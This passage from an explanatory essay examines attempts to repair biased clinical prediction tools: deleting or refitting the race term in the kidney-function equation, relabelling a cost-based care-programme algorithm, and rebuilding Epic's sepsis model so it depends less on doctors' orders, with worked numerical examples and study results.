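Deletion put the whole error on Black patients. Refitting halved it for them and created a new one, about as large, for everybody else. The difference between the groups is the same after both repairs, and more than twice what it was before, because neither equation contains anything that separates the groups well. (The old equation's overestimate for Black participants is less certain than the differences are. It disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how the various studies had measured filtration, and the difference between the groups stayed the same.)

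The refitted equation's error in each group depends on the racial makeup of the training data, in which 31.5% of participants were Black. When Inker and colleagues reweighted the data to vary that share from 0 to 100%, the error in each group changed, but the difference between the groups did not.

Most of this resembles the centring in the pneumonia model. The race term is not centred. It multiplies non-Black patients' estimates by 1, so deleting it changes only Black patients' estimates. Centring the term before deleting it would have multiplied everyone's baseline by 1.159^0.315, or about 1.05, and the man whose estimate was 57 would have had an estimate of 60.

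The rest looks like omitted-variable bias, with age as a weak proxy for race. In the training data, 14% of the participants under 40 were Black, compared with 41% of the older ones. Refitting could therefore recover a little of the lost multiplier by making the estimate fall more slowly with age, and the yearly decline did shrink from 0.71% to 0.62%. For a non-Black man with a creatinine of 0.9, refitting raises the estimate by about 3% at age 20 and 8% at age 80. Anyone can calculate this shift from the two short formulas, but in a neural network it could be spread over thousands of weights and nobody would find it by reading them.

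The result also depends on the accuracy measure. Kidney researchers often report the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. For Black participants, this share rose from 85.1% to 86.4% with deletion and to 87.2% with refitting, though the differences are within the margin of error. This measure favors equations that err low, because an estimate 30% too low is off by a factor of 1.43, while one 30% too high is off by a factor of only 1.3. But the share of Black participants whom the equation put in the correct disease stage fell from 63.2% to 59.2% with deletion and to 61.8% with refitting.

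### Millions of changed diagnoses

An error of a few units matters because many people are near a threshold. Bragg-Gresham, Zhang and colleagues deleted the race coefficient and applied the equation to national survey data in *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* (2021). The share of Black adults with an eGFR below 60 rose from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 981,038 people. Among Black veterans in the Veterans Affairs health system, it rose from 15.5% to 26.3%.

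Refitting affects fewer Black adults than deletion does, but more people overall. Inker and colleagues used a broader definition of chronic kidney disease that also counts persistent protein in the urine. They projected that deletion would add about 1.1 million Black adults to the number classified as having the disease and change nothing for anyone else. Refitting would add about 0.6 million Black adults and remove more than 3 million non-Black adults.

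In September 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the refitted equation for all US laboratories. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a 2024 review, the European laboratory federation instead kept the 2009 equation and deleted the race coefficient because fewer Black people live in Europe. This keeps the estimates accurate for the majority, but any error caused by the deletion affects only Black Europeans.

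### One cohort, two verdicts

The Chronic Renal Insufficiency Cohort (CRIC) follows US adults with kidney disease, some of whom had their filtration measured directly. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 311 Black participants whose measured filtration was between 15 and 45. The 2009 equation overestimated their filtration by 3.1 on average with the multiplier and underestimated it by 1.7 without it, so deletion seemed to improve the estimates. US patients become eligible for transplant evaluation below 20, and deleting the multiplier shortened the median time for Black participants to reach that threshold from 13.9 years to 12.0.

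Six months later, Hsu, Yang and colleagues went back to the same cohort in *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation* (2021). They grouped people in two ways and found these mean errors for the 2009 equation with its multiplier.

| Group | Black participants | Other participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured filtration below 45 | 4.0 too high | 3.2 too high |
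| Measured filtration 45 or more | 5.2 too low | 7.2 too low |
| eGFR below 45 | 0.7 too low | 1.1 too low |
| eGFR 45 or more | 0.3 too low | 3.5 too low |

The first row reproduces the overestimate for Black participants, but it also shows a nearly equal overestimate for the other participants, whose estimates never included the multiplier. When participants are grouped by eGFR, the error for Black participants almost disappears. Deleting the multiplier would then make their estimates less accurate. Those with an eGFR below 45 had a mean estimate of 33.5 and a mean measured value of 34.2, and dividing by 1.159 would lower the mean estimate to 28.9.

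An invented example with nine patients shows how this can happen.

| eGFR | Measured filtration of three patients with this eGFR |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | 30, 40, 50 |
| 50 | 40, 50, 60 |
| 60 | 50, 60, 70 |

Every eGFR here is right on average. Three patients have measured filtration below 45, with measured values of 30, 40 and 40 and eGFRs of 40, 40 and 50. Their mean eGFR is 43.3 and their mean measured value is 36.7, so the equation appears to be almost 7 too high. Subtracting 7 from every estimate to correct this would nearly eliminate the average error in this group, but would make the estimates for all nine patients 7 too low on average.

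A group selected for low measured values includes disproportionately many people whose measured value is below their estimate. Selecting for high measured values reverses this, which is why the errors in the second row of the CRIC table have the opposite sign.

Hsu and colleagues call grouping patients by measured filtration problematic, and it is for a doctor, who sees only the estimate. But a patient whose true filtration is 18 has good reason to ask how often people like her get an estimate above 20, and answering that fairly requires a comparison group. In the first row of the CRIC table, deleting the multiplier lowers the mean estimate for Black participants from 35.9 to 31.0, which is 0.9 too low, while the mean for other participants stays 3.2 too high. The difference in error between the groups grows from 0.8 to 4.1 and reverses direction. The case for deletion in this cohort is therefore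 weak even with Zelnick and colleagues' grouping.

However, CRIC is not an independent test of the 2009 equation. Umeukeje and colleagues note that a pooled dataset of 8,254 people includes early CRIC participants, and CKD-EPI appears to have fitted the equation to that dataset. Some of the good agreement may therefore come from testing the equation on people whose data were used to fit it.

The dispute also affects how to read their tally of 12 studies, because the study by Zelnick and colleagues is one of only three from the United States. In one of the other two, deletion turned an error of zero into an underestimate of 4.0. In the other, it reduced the error in people with HIV but increased it in people without HIV. Most of the support for deletion thus comes from countries where the multiplier had never fitted.

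### Pooled results and newer tests

Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, combined 12 studies with 44,721 patients. They define bias as measured minus estimated filtration, so a positive number means the equation underestimates filtration. (Both CRIC papers subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed.) For creatinine-based equations, the pooled bias was +2.1 in Black participants (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 4.4) and +1.3 in other participants.

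These averages can't show which repair is better, because they combine results from equations with the multiplier, without it, and refitted, and because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The individual results for Black participants ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low. The largest underestimate came from the equation with the multiplier deleted, in a study of potential kidney donors that included only 37 Black people.

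Newer studies mostly test the refitted equation outside the United States. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), Lamb, Barratt and colleagues measured filtration in 1,167 adults in England. The refitted equation had a mean error of 0.0, while the 2009 version was 2.5 too low on average. However, slightly fewer of the refitted equation's estimates were within 30% of the measured value (88.0%, compared with 90.2%). Only 60 participants were Black, and Lamb and colleagues call for more research on which equation suits Black people. *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate* (2026), a study of 3,838 patients, found that refitting increased an existing overestimate from 10.4% to 12.1%.

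*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a 2026 study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, found that the refitted equation lowered kidney function estimates for Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants but agreed almost perfectly with the old one on who had kidney disease. Such close agreement would be expected if few participants were near the threshold, and comparing two estimates can't show which is right.

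### Measuring something else

A third option is to replace creatinine, the source of the difference between the groups. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried several replacements for race in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, using data from 1,248 CRIC participants. At the same creatinine, age and sex, measured filtration was 12.8% higher in Black participants. Adding height, fat-free mass and two other body measurements reduced the difference only to 8.7%, so muscle mass, as far as they could measure it, explains only part of it.

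Cystatin C, a protein that cells release at a steady rate, worked much better. An equation with cystatin C, age and sex underestimated filtration by only about 0.3 in both groups, and adding race did not improve it. In Inker and colleagues' data, a refitted equation with both creatinine and cystatin C gave estimates that were 0.1 too low for Black participants and 2.9 too high for other participants.

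*Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of the problem remains when a laboratory uses creatinine alone. It compares the refitted creatinine equation with the refitted combined equation in US survey data. The creatinine equation put about a quarter of Black participants, and 13% of the other participants, in a worse stage than the combined equation did. The combined equation is also an estimate, so the creatinine equation may have staged some of these people correctly.

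Cystatin C has practical problems of its own. Lamb and colleagues put the cost at about £3.80 a test, compared with £0.43 for creatinine. They also found that one manufacturer's test gave results that were too high. Before recalibration, 72.5% of the estimates from cystatin C alone were within 30% of measured filtration, and after recalibration 89.5% were.

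## Care-programme selection: a bias with no feature to remove

The 2009 kidney equation had an explicit race multiplier that could be deleted. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial product that had no race input but still ranked healthier White patients alongside sicker Black patients.

The product chose patients for "high-risk care management", which US health systems offer to people with complicated health problems. Patients get dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are limited because they are expensive, so health systems buy algorithms to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

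Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the care programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm's inputs were age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, taken from the previous year's insurance claims.

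At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Physical measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia, higher cholesterol, and systolic blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

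The label was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year. This choice was normal in the industry and reasonable, since these programmes are partly meant to save money and sick people cost more. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

The test that Obermeyer and colleagues applied is a form of calibration. For a score R and an outcome Y, it requires that

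E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

so that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. If Y is cost, the algorithm roughly passes. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. If Y is the number of chronic conditions, it fails.

Both results can hold because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients who were equally sick. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their average cost was still higher overall ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't be the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, jobs and childcare that make appointments harder to keep, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own attitudes.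 They can't separate these with their data, but the repair doesn't depend on knowing which matters most.

In the pneumonia data, treatment had changed who died. Here the label is the amount of treatment itself, and the scores can be unfair even if every input is correct.

### What deleting inputs can and can't do

An invented example has four patients whose costs stay the same from year to year. Each chronic condition costs $1,000 a year, and each specialist visit costs $1,000.

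| Patient | Chronic conditions | Specialist visits | Cost last year and next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (White) | 4 | 4 | $8,000 |
| B (White) | 3 | 3 | $6,000 |
| C (Black) | 4 | 1 | $5,000 |
| D (Black) | 3 | 1 | $4,000 |

The programme has two places. If need means the number of conditions, the places should go to A and C. A model that predicts cost from the other three columns (conditions, visits and last year's cost) selects A and B.

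Suppose the developer suspects that last year's cost is causing the bias, deletes it and retrains. The new model adds $1,000 per condition to $1,000 per visit and makes the same four predictions. Deleting either the visits or the conditions instead also changes nothing, because last year's cost still predicts next year's. Retraining on a million more patients like these, or with a better method, would only bring the predictions closer to the last column, where B is already ahead of C.

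*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, overgeneralises from the case in its rule that an algorithm that predicts a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. The same four patients provide a counterexample. If the developer deletes *both* last year's cost and the visits, the model can use only the number of conditions. It predicts $6,500 for A and C (the average of $8,000 and $5,000) and $5,000 for B and D. The right patients now come first, although the label is still cost.

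Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found this effect in a synthetic version of the hospital's data released with the 2019 study. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs and the other on only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It isn't clear how much of this gain the commercial product could have had, because the larger model used race, which the product already left out.

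Their paper also proves a condition under which dropping a feature helps. If, among patients who are alike on all the other features, a higher value of the feature goes with higher cost but lower or equal need, a linear model trained on cost will predict need better without that feature. Specialist visits meet this condition in the example, since A and C have equal need but different numbers of visits.

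Checking the condition requires some knowledge of need. A hospital that has measured need for all its patients can train on it and doesn't have to pick features. For a hospital that hasn't, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample and using it to decide which features to keep. However, the edited model will look worse by the usual measure. In the example, its cost predictions are off by $1,500 for A and C and by $1,000 for B and D, while the original model's are perfect, so a developer who judged the edited model by those predictions would reject it.

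### Changing the label

To try the more direct repair, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three left out race and differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

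| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group selected for the programme. The new group was also sicker but accounted for less spending, so a buyer who cares only about cost would prefer the original label.

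The study's best-known figure, which is larger, comes from a simulation that replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result measures the disparity but is a poor target for a repair, because the swaps never gave a place to sick White patients below the threshold and relied on illness in the year after the score, which can't be known in advance.

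The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. Among them, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Illness that nobody diagnosed

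The 84% is a reduction in excess *recorded* illness. A chronic condition enters the data only after someone diagnoses it, and the barriers that lower Black patients' costs can also keep them from being diagnosed. If patient C's fourth condition had gone undiagnosed, the new label would be three, and C would tie with B. Checking the label against diagnosed conditions would not reveal the error, because the same condition would be missing from both.

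*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, race and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Its scores underestimate the risk of having the disease in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes a label that measures the wrong thing, as cost does, from one that measures the right thing but with larger errors in one group. Replacing cost with diagnoses probably exchanges a large problem of the first kind for a smaller problem of the second. Adding more records of the same sort won't fix the second problem, because diagnoses will be missing from those records too.

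Blood tests and blood pressure offer a better check, because none of the three models was trained to predict them. Obermeyer and colleagues had already used them to reveal the original algorithm's bias. They could check a replacement by comparing, say, the blood sugar of Black and White patients at each level of the new score. In the 2021 playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend repeating such comparisons after every change. The 2019 paper's table of results for the new models covers costs and chronic conditions but no blood tests.

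Blood test results are available only for patients who were tested. The playbook describes an organisation that wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar. Training on everyone would have meant treating untested patients as healthy. The organisation instead trained its model only on tested patients, applied it to the untested ones, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest predicted risk. Early results disproportionately identified patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods as high risk. The kits would provide results missing from the old records, which could show that the model's predictions were wrong.

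Even with a perfect measure of illness, the developers would be assuming that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse, and finding out who benefits requires comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

### After 2019

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm, which its subsidiary Optum had developed. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. In its reply to the study, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019), the company welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" and added that doctors' knowledge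 of their patients mattered most in selection.

The cost predictions were good, which is how the bias arose. The point about doctors is fairer, but the hospital's data give it little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

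Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested its own risk models against the study's definition of bias. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were working unpaid with the original algorithm's manufacturer and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. Their 2021 playbook says that retrained algorithms are fairer and work better "for everyone". That can't be literally true when the number of places is fixed, since each newly selected patient displaces another. The playbook gives no figures for the manufacturer's algorithm in use with a new label, so the 84% remains a result from a trial on past records.

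## Sepsis alerts: removing antibiotic orders and rebuilding the model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic medical records, rebuilt its flawed sepsis model. The repair went further than a trial on past records, because hospitals began switching to the new version and outside researchers tested both versions on patients.

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want a warning before doctors notice it.

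Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model came out in 2018. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes, and an alert appears when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic's records cover 54% of US patients, according to a company statement cited in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), so a flaw could affect many people.

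### Orders that reveal suspicion

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression with 50 inputs. They included vital signs, test results and medication orders, as Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki for *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* in 2021. The medication orders included antibiotics, and an antibiotic order mostly reflects what the doctor already suspects.

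In June 2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published an evaluation of version 1 on nearly 30,000 University of Michigan patients. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%), and 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model rarely found a case that staff had overlooked, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

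These results show that the model was weak, but not whether it depended on doctors' suspicions. Answering that requires looking at when each score was calculated.

### Stopping the clock before treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The table uses an invented patient to show how the test works. Each score comes just after the event beside it.

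| Time | Event | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:00 | She arrives with a fever | 2 |
| 10:00 | Her breathing gets faster | 4 |
| 10:30 | A doctor orders blood cultures and a lactate test | 7 |
| 11:00 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 14 |
| 13:00 | Her record meets the criteria for sepsis | 20 |
| 16:00 | She moves to intensive care | 45 |

(A blood culture is an attempt to grow bacteria from the patient's blood. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis.)

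The analyst first finds the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which here is at 10:30. The analyst then discards every score from that time on and keeps the highest remaining score, which is 4. The same is done for every other stay, except that if a patient never gets such an order and never develops sepsis, the analyst takes the highest of all scores up to discharge. Finally, the analyst calculates the AUROC from these highest scores.

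Suppose a patient without sepsis has a highest score of 5. The woman with sepsis ranks above him if all her scores count (her highest is 45) or if only those before 13:00 count (14), but below him if only those before 10:30 count (4). Michigan's alert threshold was 6, so her alert would have appeared just after the doctor had acted.

Kamran and colleagues found this pattern on a large scale.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
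| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria. The second row therefore includes many scores from after a doctor already suspected sepsis, even though it looks like a test of early warning.

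The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 cannot be attributed entirely to the model's dependence on doctors, because moving the cut-off earlier also leaves the model with less data. The median patient with sepsis had 22 clinical orders on record at the first relevant order and 79 when the criteria were met. The earlier cut-off also leaves fewer scores from which to take a maximum. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. A patient with days of scores has more chances to get a high one, which may be why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5.

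To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of about 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. The 0.06 difference is a better estimate than the full 0.15 of how much version 1 gained from doctors' actions, but it is still rough because the two models differed in other ways.

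The comparison model also comes closest to a published test of retraining without the suspect features. Under the usual test, it did almost as well as Epic's model. On predictions made before the first order, it did slightly better than Epic's model, but no better than chance. Leaving out the orders made the results reflect more accurately how little the model could predict, but didn't supply the early signs of sepsis that both models lacked.

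Antibiotic orders were probably not the only problem. Kamran and colleagues repeated the test for each kind of order separately, and AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when they counted only predictions made before the blood culture order. Using intravenous fluids as the cutoff barely mattered (0.61). Cultures and lactate tests tend to come before treatment, which makes the prediction harder, so these figures can't be used to rank the model's inputs. But they suggest that if Epic deleted the antibiotic orders, other inputs could still reveal a doctor's suspicion, just as the other charges on a heart-attack patient's bill would if someone deleted the troponin test.

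A model that repeats a doctor's suspicion may still be useful. Siwicki's interview describes a randomised trial of the Epic warning at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Emergency patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the warning got antibiotics almost an hour sooner. This may be because the alert sped up treatment for patients somebody was already worried about. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

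### What changed in version 2

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began developing a new model in February 2021, four months before the critical evaluation appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022. Other accounts date the release to November. The new model differs from the old one in almost every important respect.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees: many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it |
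| Training data | Three health organisations, with the same weights for every customer | Three health organisations at first, then usually the hospital's own records |
| Label | An older definition of sepsis | Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition |
| Inputs | 50, including medication orders | 66, chosen from 900 candidates and including medication administration |

The published evidence doesn't establish that Epic removed the antibiotic inputs. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which draws on internal company documents, reports only that Epic was "reducing its reliance on clinician orders for antibiotics". Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained version 2 at their own hospitals. Their paper, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, lists "medication administration" and "procedures" among the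 model's inputs but doesn't specify which medications.

If the rebuilt model's inputs include antibiotics, Epic may have replaced the order with the dose. A nurse gives the dose after the doctor orders it, so the model's predictions would still reflect the doctor's suspicion, only later. The public can't check this because Epic makes the full description of the model available only to its customers. Local training doesn't rule it out, because the hospital fits the weights to inputs that Epic specifies.

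Version 2 depends on at least one staff action, ordering a complete blood count. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because these scores vary too much. A blood count is routine, so it reveals much less about clinicians' suspicions than an antibiotic order does. Still, 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan met the sepsis criteria within that first hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand.

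### Testing the rebuilt model

The largest test of version 2 covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) collected scores as hospitals used the model, then evaluated it using only the scores recorded before various cutoff times. The table shows the AUROC at each system.

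| Scores that count | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Also before an antibiotic order | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Also before a lactate order | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Also before a culture order | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Before the earliest of these orders | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The largest fall is 0.03. At the hospitals in this study, version 2 clearly wasn't just waiting for a doctor to order something.

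At Michigan, the AUROC before any order was 0.47 for the original model and 0.80 for the rebuilt one, but some of that difference may come from the patients studied rather than the repair. Kamran and colleagues, who tested the original model, studied only patients admitted to hospital, while Wong and colleagues also included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Someone with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below someone about to develop sepsis, so including such patients can raise the AUROC. The two systems with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, also had the shortest visits, with a median of about five hours for patients without sepsis.

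Version 1 kept running in the background, so the two versions can be compared more fairly on the same visits. Version 1's AUROC before sepsis ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and version 2's was higher at every one. Wong and colleagues report that version 2 also did better when they used only predictions made before the first order. The improvement is therefore real, but much smaller than the difference between the two Michigan figures.

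Version 2 was triggering live alerts during this study, so it could have influenced the outcomes it predicted. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders help classify the patient as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its scores. They found an AUROC of 0.89 across 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in 2024.

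### The fall before the lactate test

Dutta and colleagues also applied Kamran and colleagues' test, which uses only scores from before a culture or antibiotic order. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 didn't fall, but this is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the way Dutta and colleagues timed sepsis made a fall unlikely. They set the start of Sepsis-3 at the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the scores behind the original AUROC of 0.89 already came from before that point, and the test removed very few of them.

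The 0.89 is therefore the useful result, since it is already close to the model's performance before cultures and antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues also used a definition from Medicare, the US public insurer, that times sepsis by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. With that definition, the AUROC did fall slightly when they ended the evaluation at cultures or antibiotics.

Stopping at the first lactate order had a much larger effect, lowering the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. One explanation is that version 2 still relies on doctors' suspicions, and that a lactate order is often the first sign of them. In Kamran and colleagues' data, lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of the sepsis cases.

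The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), however, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. AUPRC summarises what share of flagged patients have sepsis as the threshold varies. For a random score, it is roughly the share of all patients who have sepsis. If the model had simply got worse at ranking the same patients, AUPRC should have fallen too.

A change in the patients could produce both results. If the analysis kept only scores that came before a lactate order, patients who never had one would drop out, and most of them weren't very sick. Suppose there are 30 patients with sepsis, 300 who are seriously ill without it, and 700 with minor complaints. A patient with sepsis outranks a seriously ill one 75% of the time and one with a minor complaint 95% of the time. The AUROC is

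0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.89.

Without the 700 minor cases, it is 0.75, although no patient's score has changed. Removing those cases also raises the share of patients with sepsis from 2.9% to 9.1%. Each threshold now catches the same sepsis cases with fewer false alarms, so the AUPRC goes up.

The numbers in this example are invented to fit, but other results support the same conclusion. Among patients admitted to Mass General Brigham through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 *without* a cut-off at the lactate order. Wong and colleagues seem to have moved the cut-off to the lactate order only for patients with sepsis, leaving the comparison group unchanged, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.02.

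Patient mix is therefore probably the main reason for the fall. But each health system trains its own version of the model, and the one at Mass General Brigham may also rely more on lactate tests than the others do. Researchers could check this by calculating the AUROC twice for only the patients who had a lactate test, first with all scores before sepsis and then with only those before the lactate order. Because the patients would be the same both times, any fall would have to come from the scores.

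### Antibiotics in the label

Whatever Epic did to the antibiotic inputs, the new label depends on antibiotics. In the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis if two things happen close together:

- someone orders a culture of a body fluid, and the patient gets at least two doses of antibiotics, the first within a set time of the culture order;
- a score for organ dysfunction rises by at least two points.

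The first condition records what clinicians did. A patient with an infection and failing organs whom nobody tests or treats doesn't count as having sepsis. If the model flags that patient, the study records a false alarm, even though the hospital bought the model to catch such patients. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out untreated cases.

This creates two problems. The simpler one is *incorporation bias*, which Prasad (2023) defines as using predictors that also help to determine the outcome. If a model uses antibiotic data to predict a label based partly on antibiotic data, its input already contains part of the answer. Using only data from before the antibiotic order removes this advantage from the test.

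It can't remove the other problem, which is that a model could learn from age, diagnoses and nurses' notes which patients a hospital's doctors will worry about. Its scores would come before any order and would predict the label well. They would be less accurate for patients whose sepsis doctors tend to miss, but the test wouldn't show this because it counts those patients as not having sepsis. Changing the label can repair a model, as the care-programme case showed, but here the new label brings back some of what Epic was trying to remove from the inputs.

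There is no evidence that version 2 does this to any great extent. Its AUROC at Mass General Brigham was even higher, 0.94, for the Medicare definition, which relies more on vital signs and organ function. The best available check would be for doctors to review patient records by hand, including those of untreated patients with high scores. Wong and colleagues describe manual review as the standard for judging automated labels, but reviewing 227,091 visits this way would be slow.

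### Which change helped?

Epic changed the type of model, the inputs, the label and the training data at the same time, so comparing the versions can't show how much the antibiotic change contributed. Better fitting to local patients could explain much of the gain. The new label could too, because both studies tested version 2 on the definition it was trained to predict, while version 1 was trained on a different one.

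Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 stays and emergency visits at three hospitals near Boston. It reached an AUROC of 0.86, within the range for the locally trained versions. Local training therefore can't be essential to good performance, though it may still help. The studies differed in their patients and in how they chose scores, so the difference between their AUROCs wouldn't measure the effect of local training.

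A direct test would compare two copies of version 2 that differ only in whether they receive medication data. Epic could also have run a simpler test on version 1, which had a separate weight for each input, by setting the antibiotic weights to zero or refitting the model without those inputs. The published studies report neither test. They show that a complete rebuild produced a better model, but not whether removing the antibiotic orders alone would have helped.

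### Too many alerts, and two versions in use

Because sepsis is rare, most alerts can be wrong even when a model has a high AUROC. At thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged in Wong and colleagues' study had sepsis. When each score is assessed separately, a hospital would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

The usual way of calculating AUROC hides some of this burden because it counts only the highest score from each stay. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, the average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts, which can suppress a correct alert that follows a false one. Muting them for eight hours lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53.

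Many hospitals don't have even this imperfect fix. In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 health organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still running version 1, three years after Epic released its replacement.

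## Chest X-rays: removing markers, borders and tubes from the image

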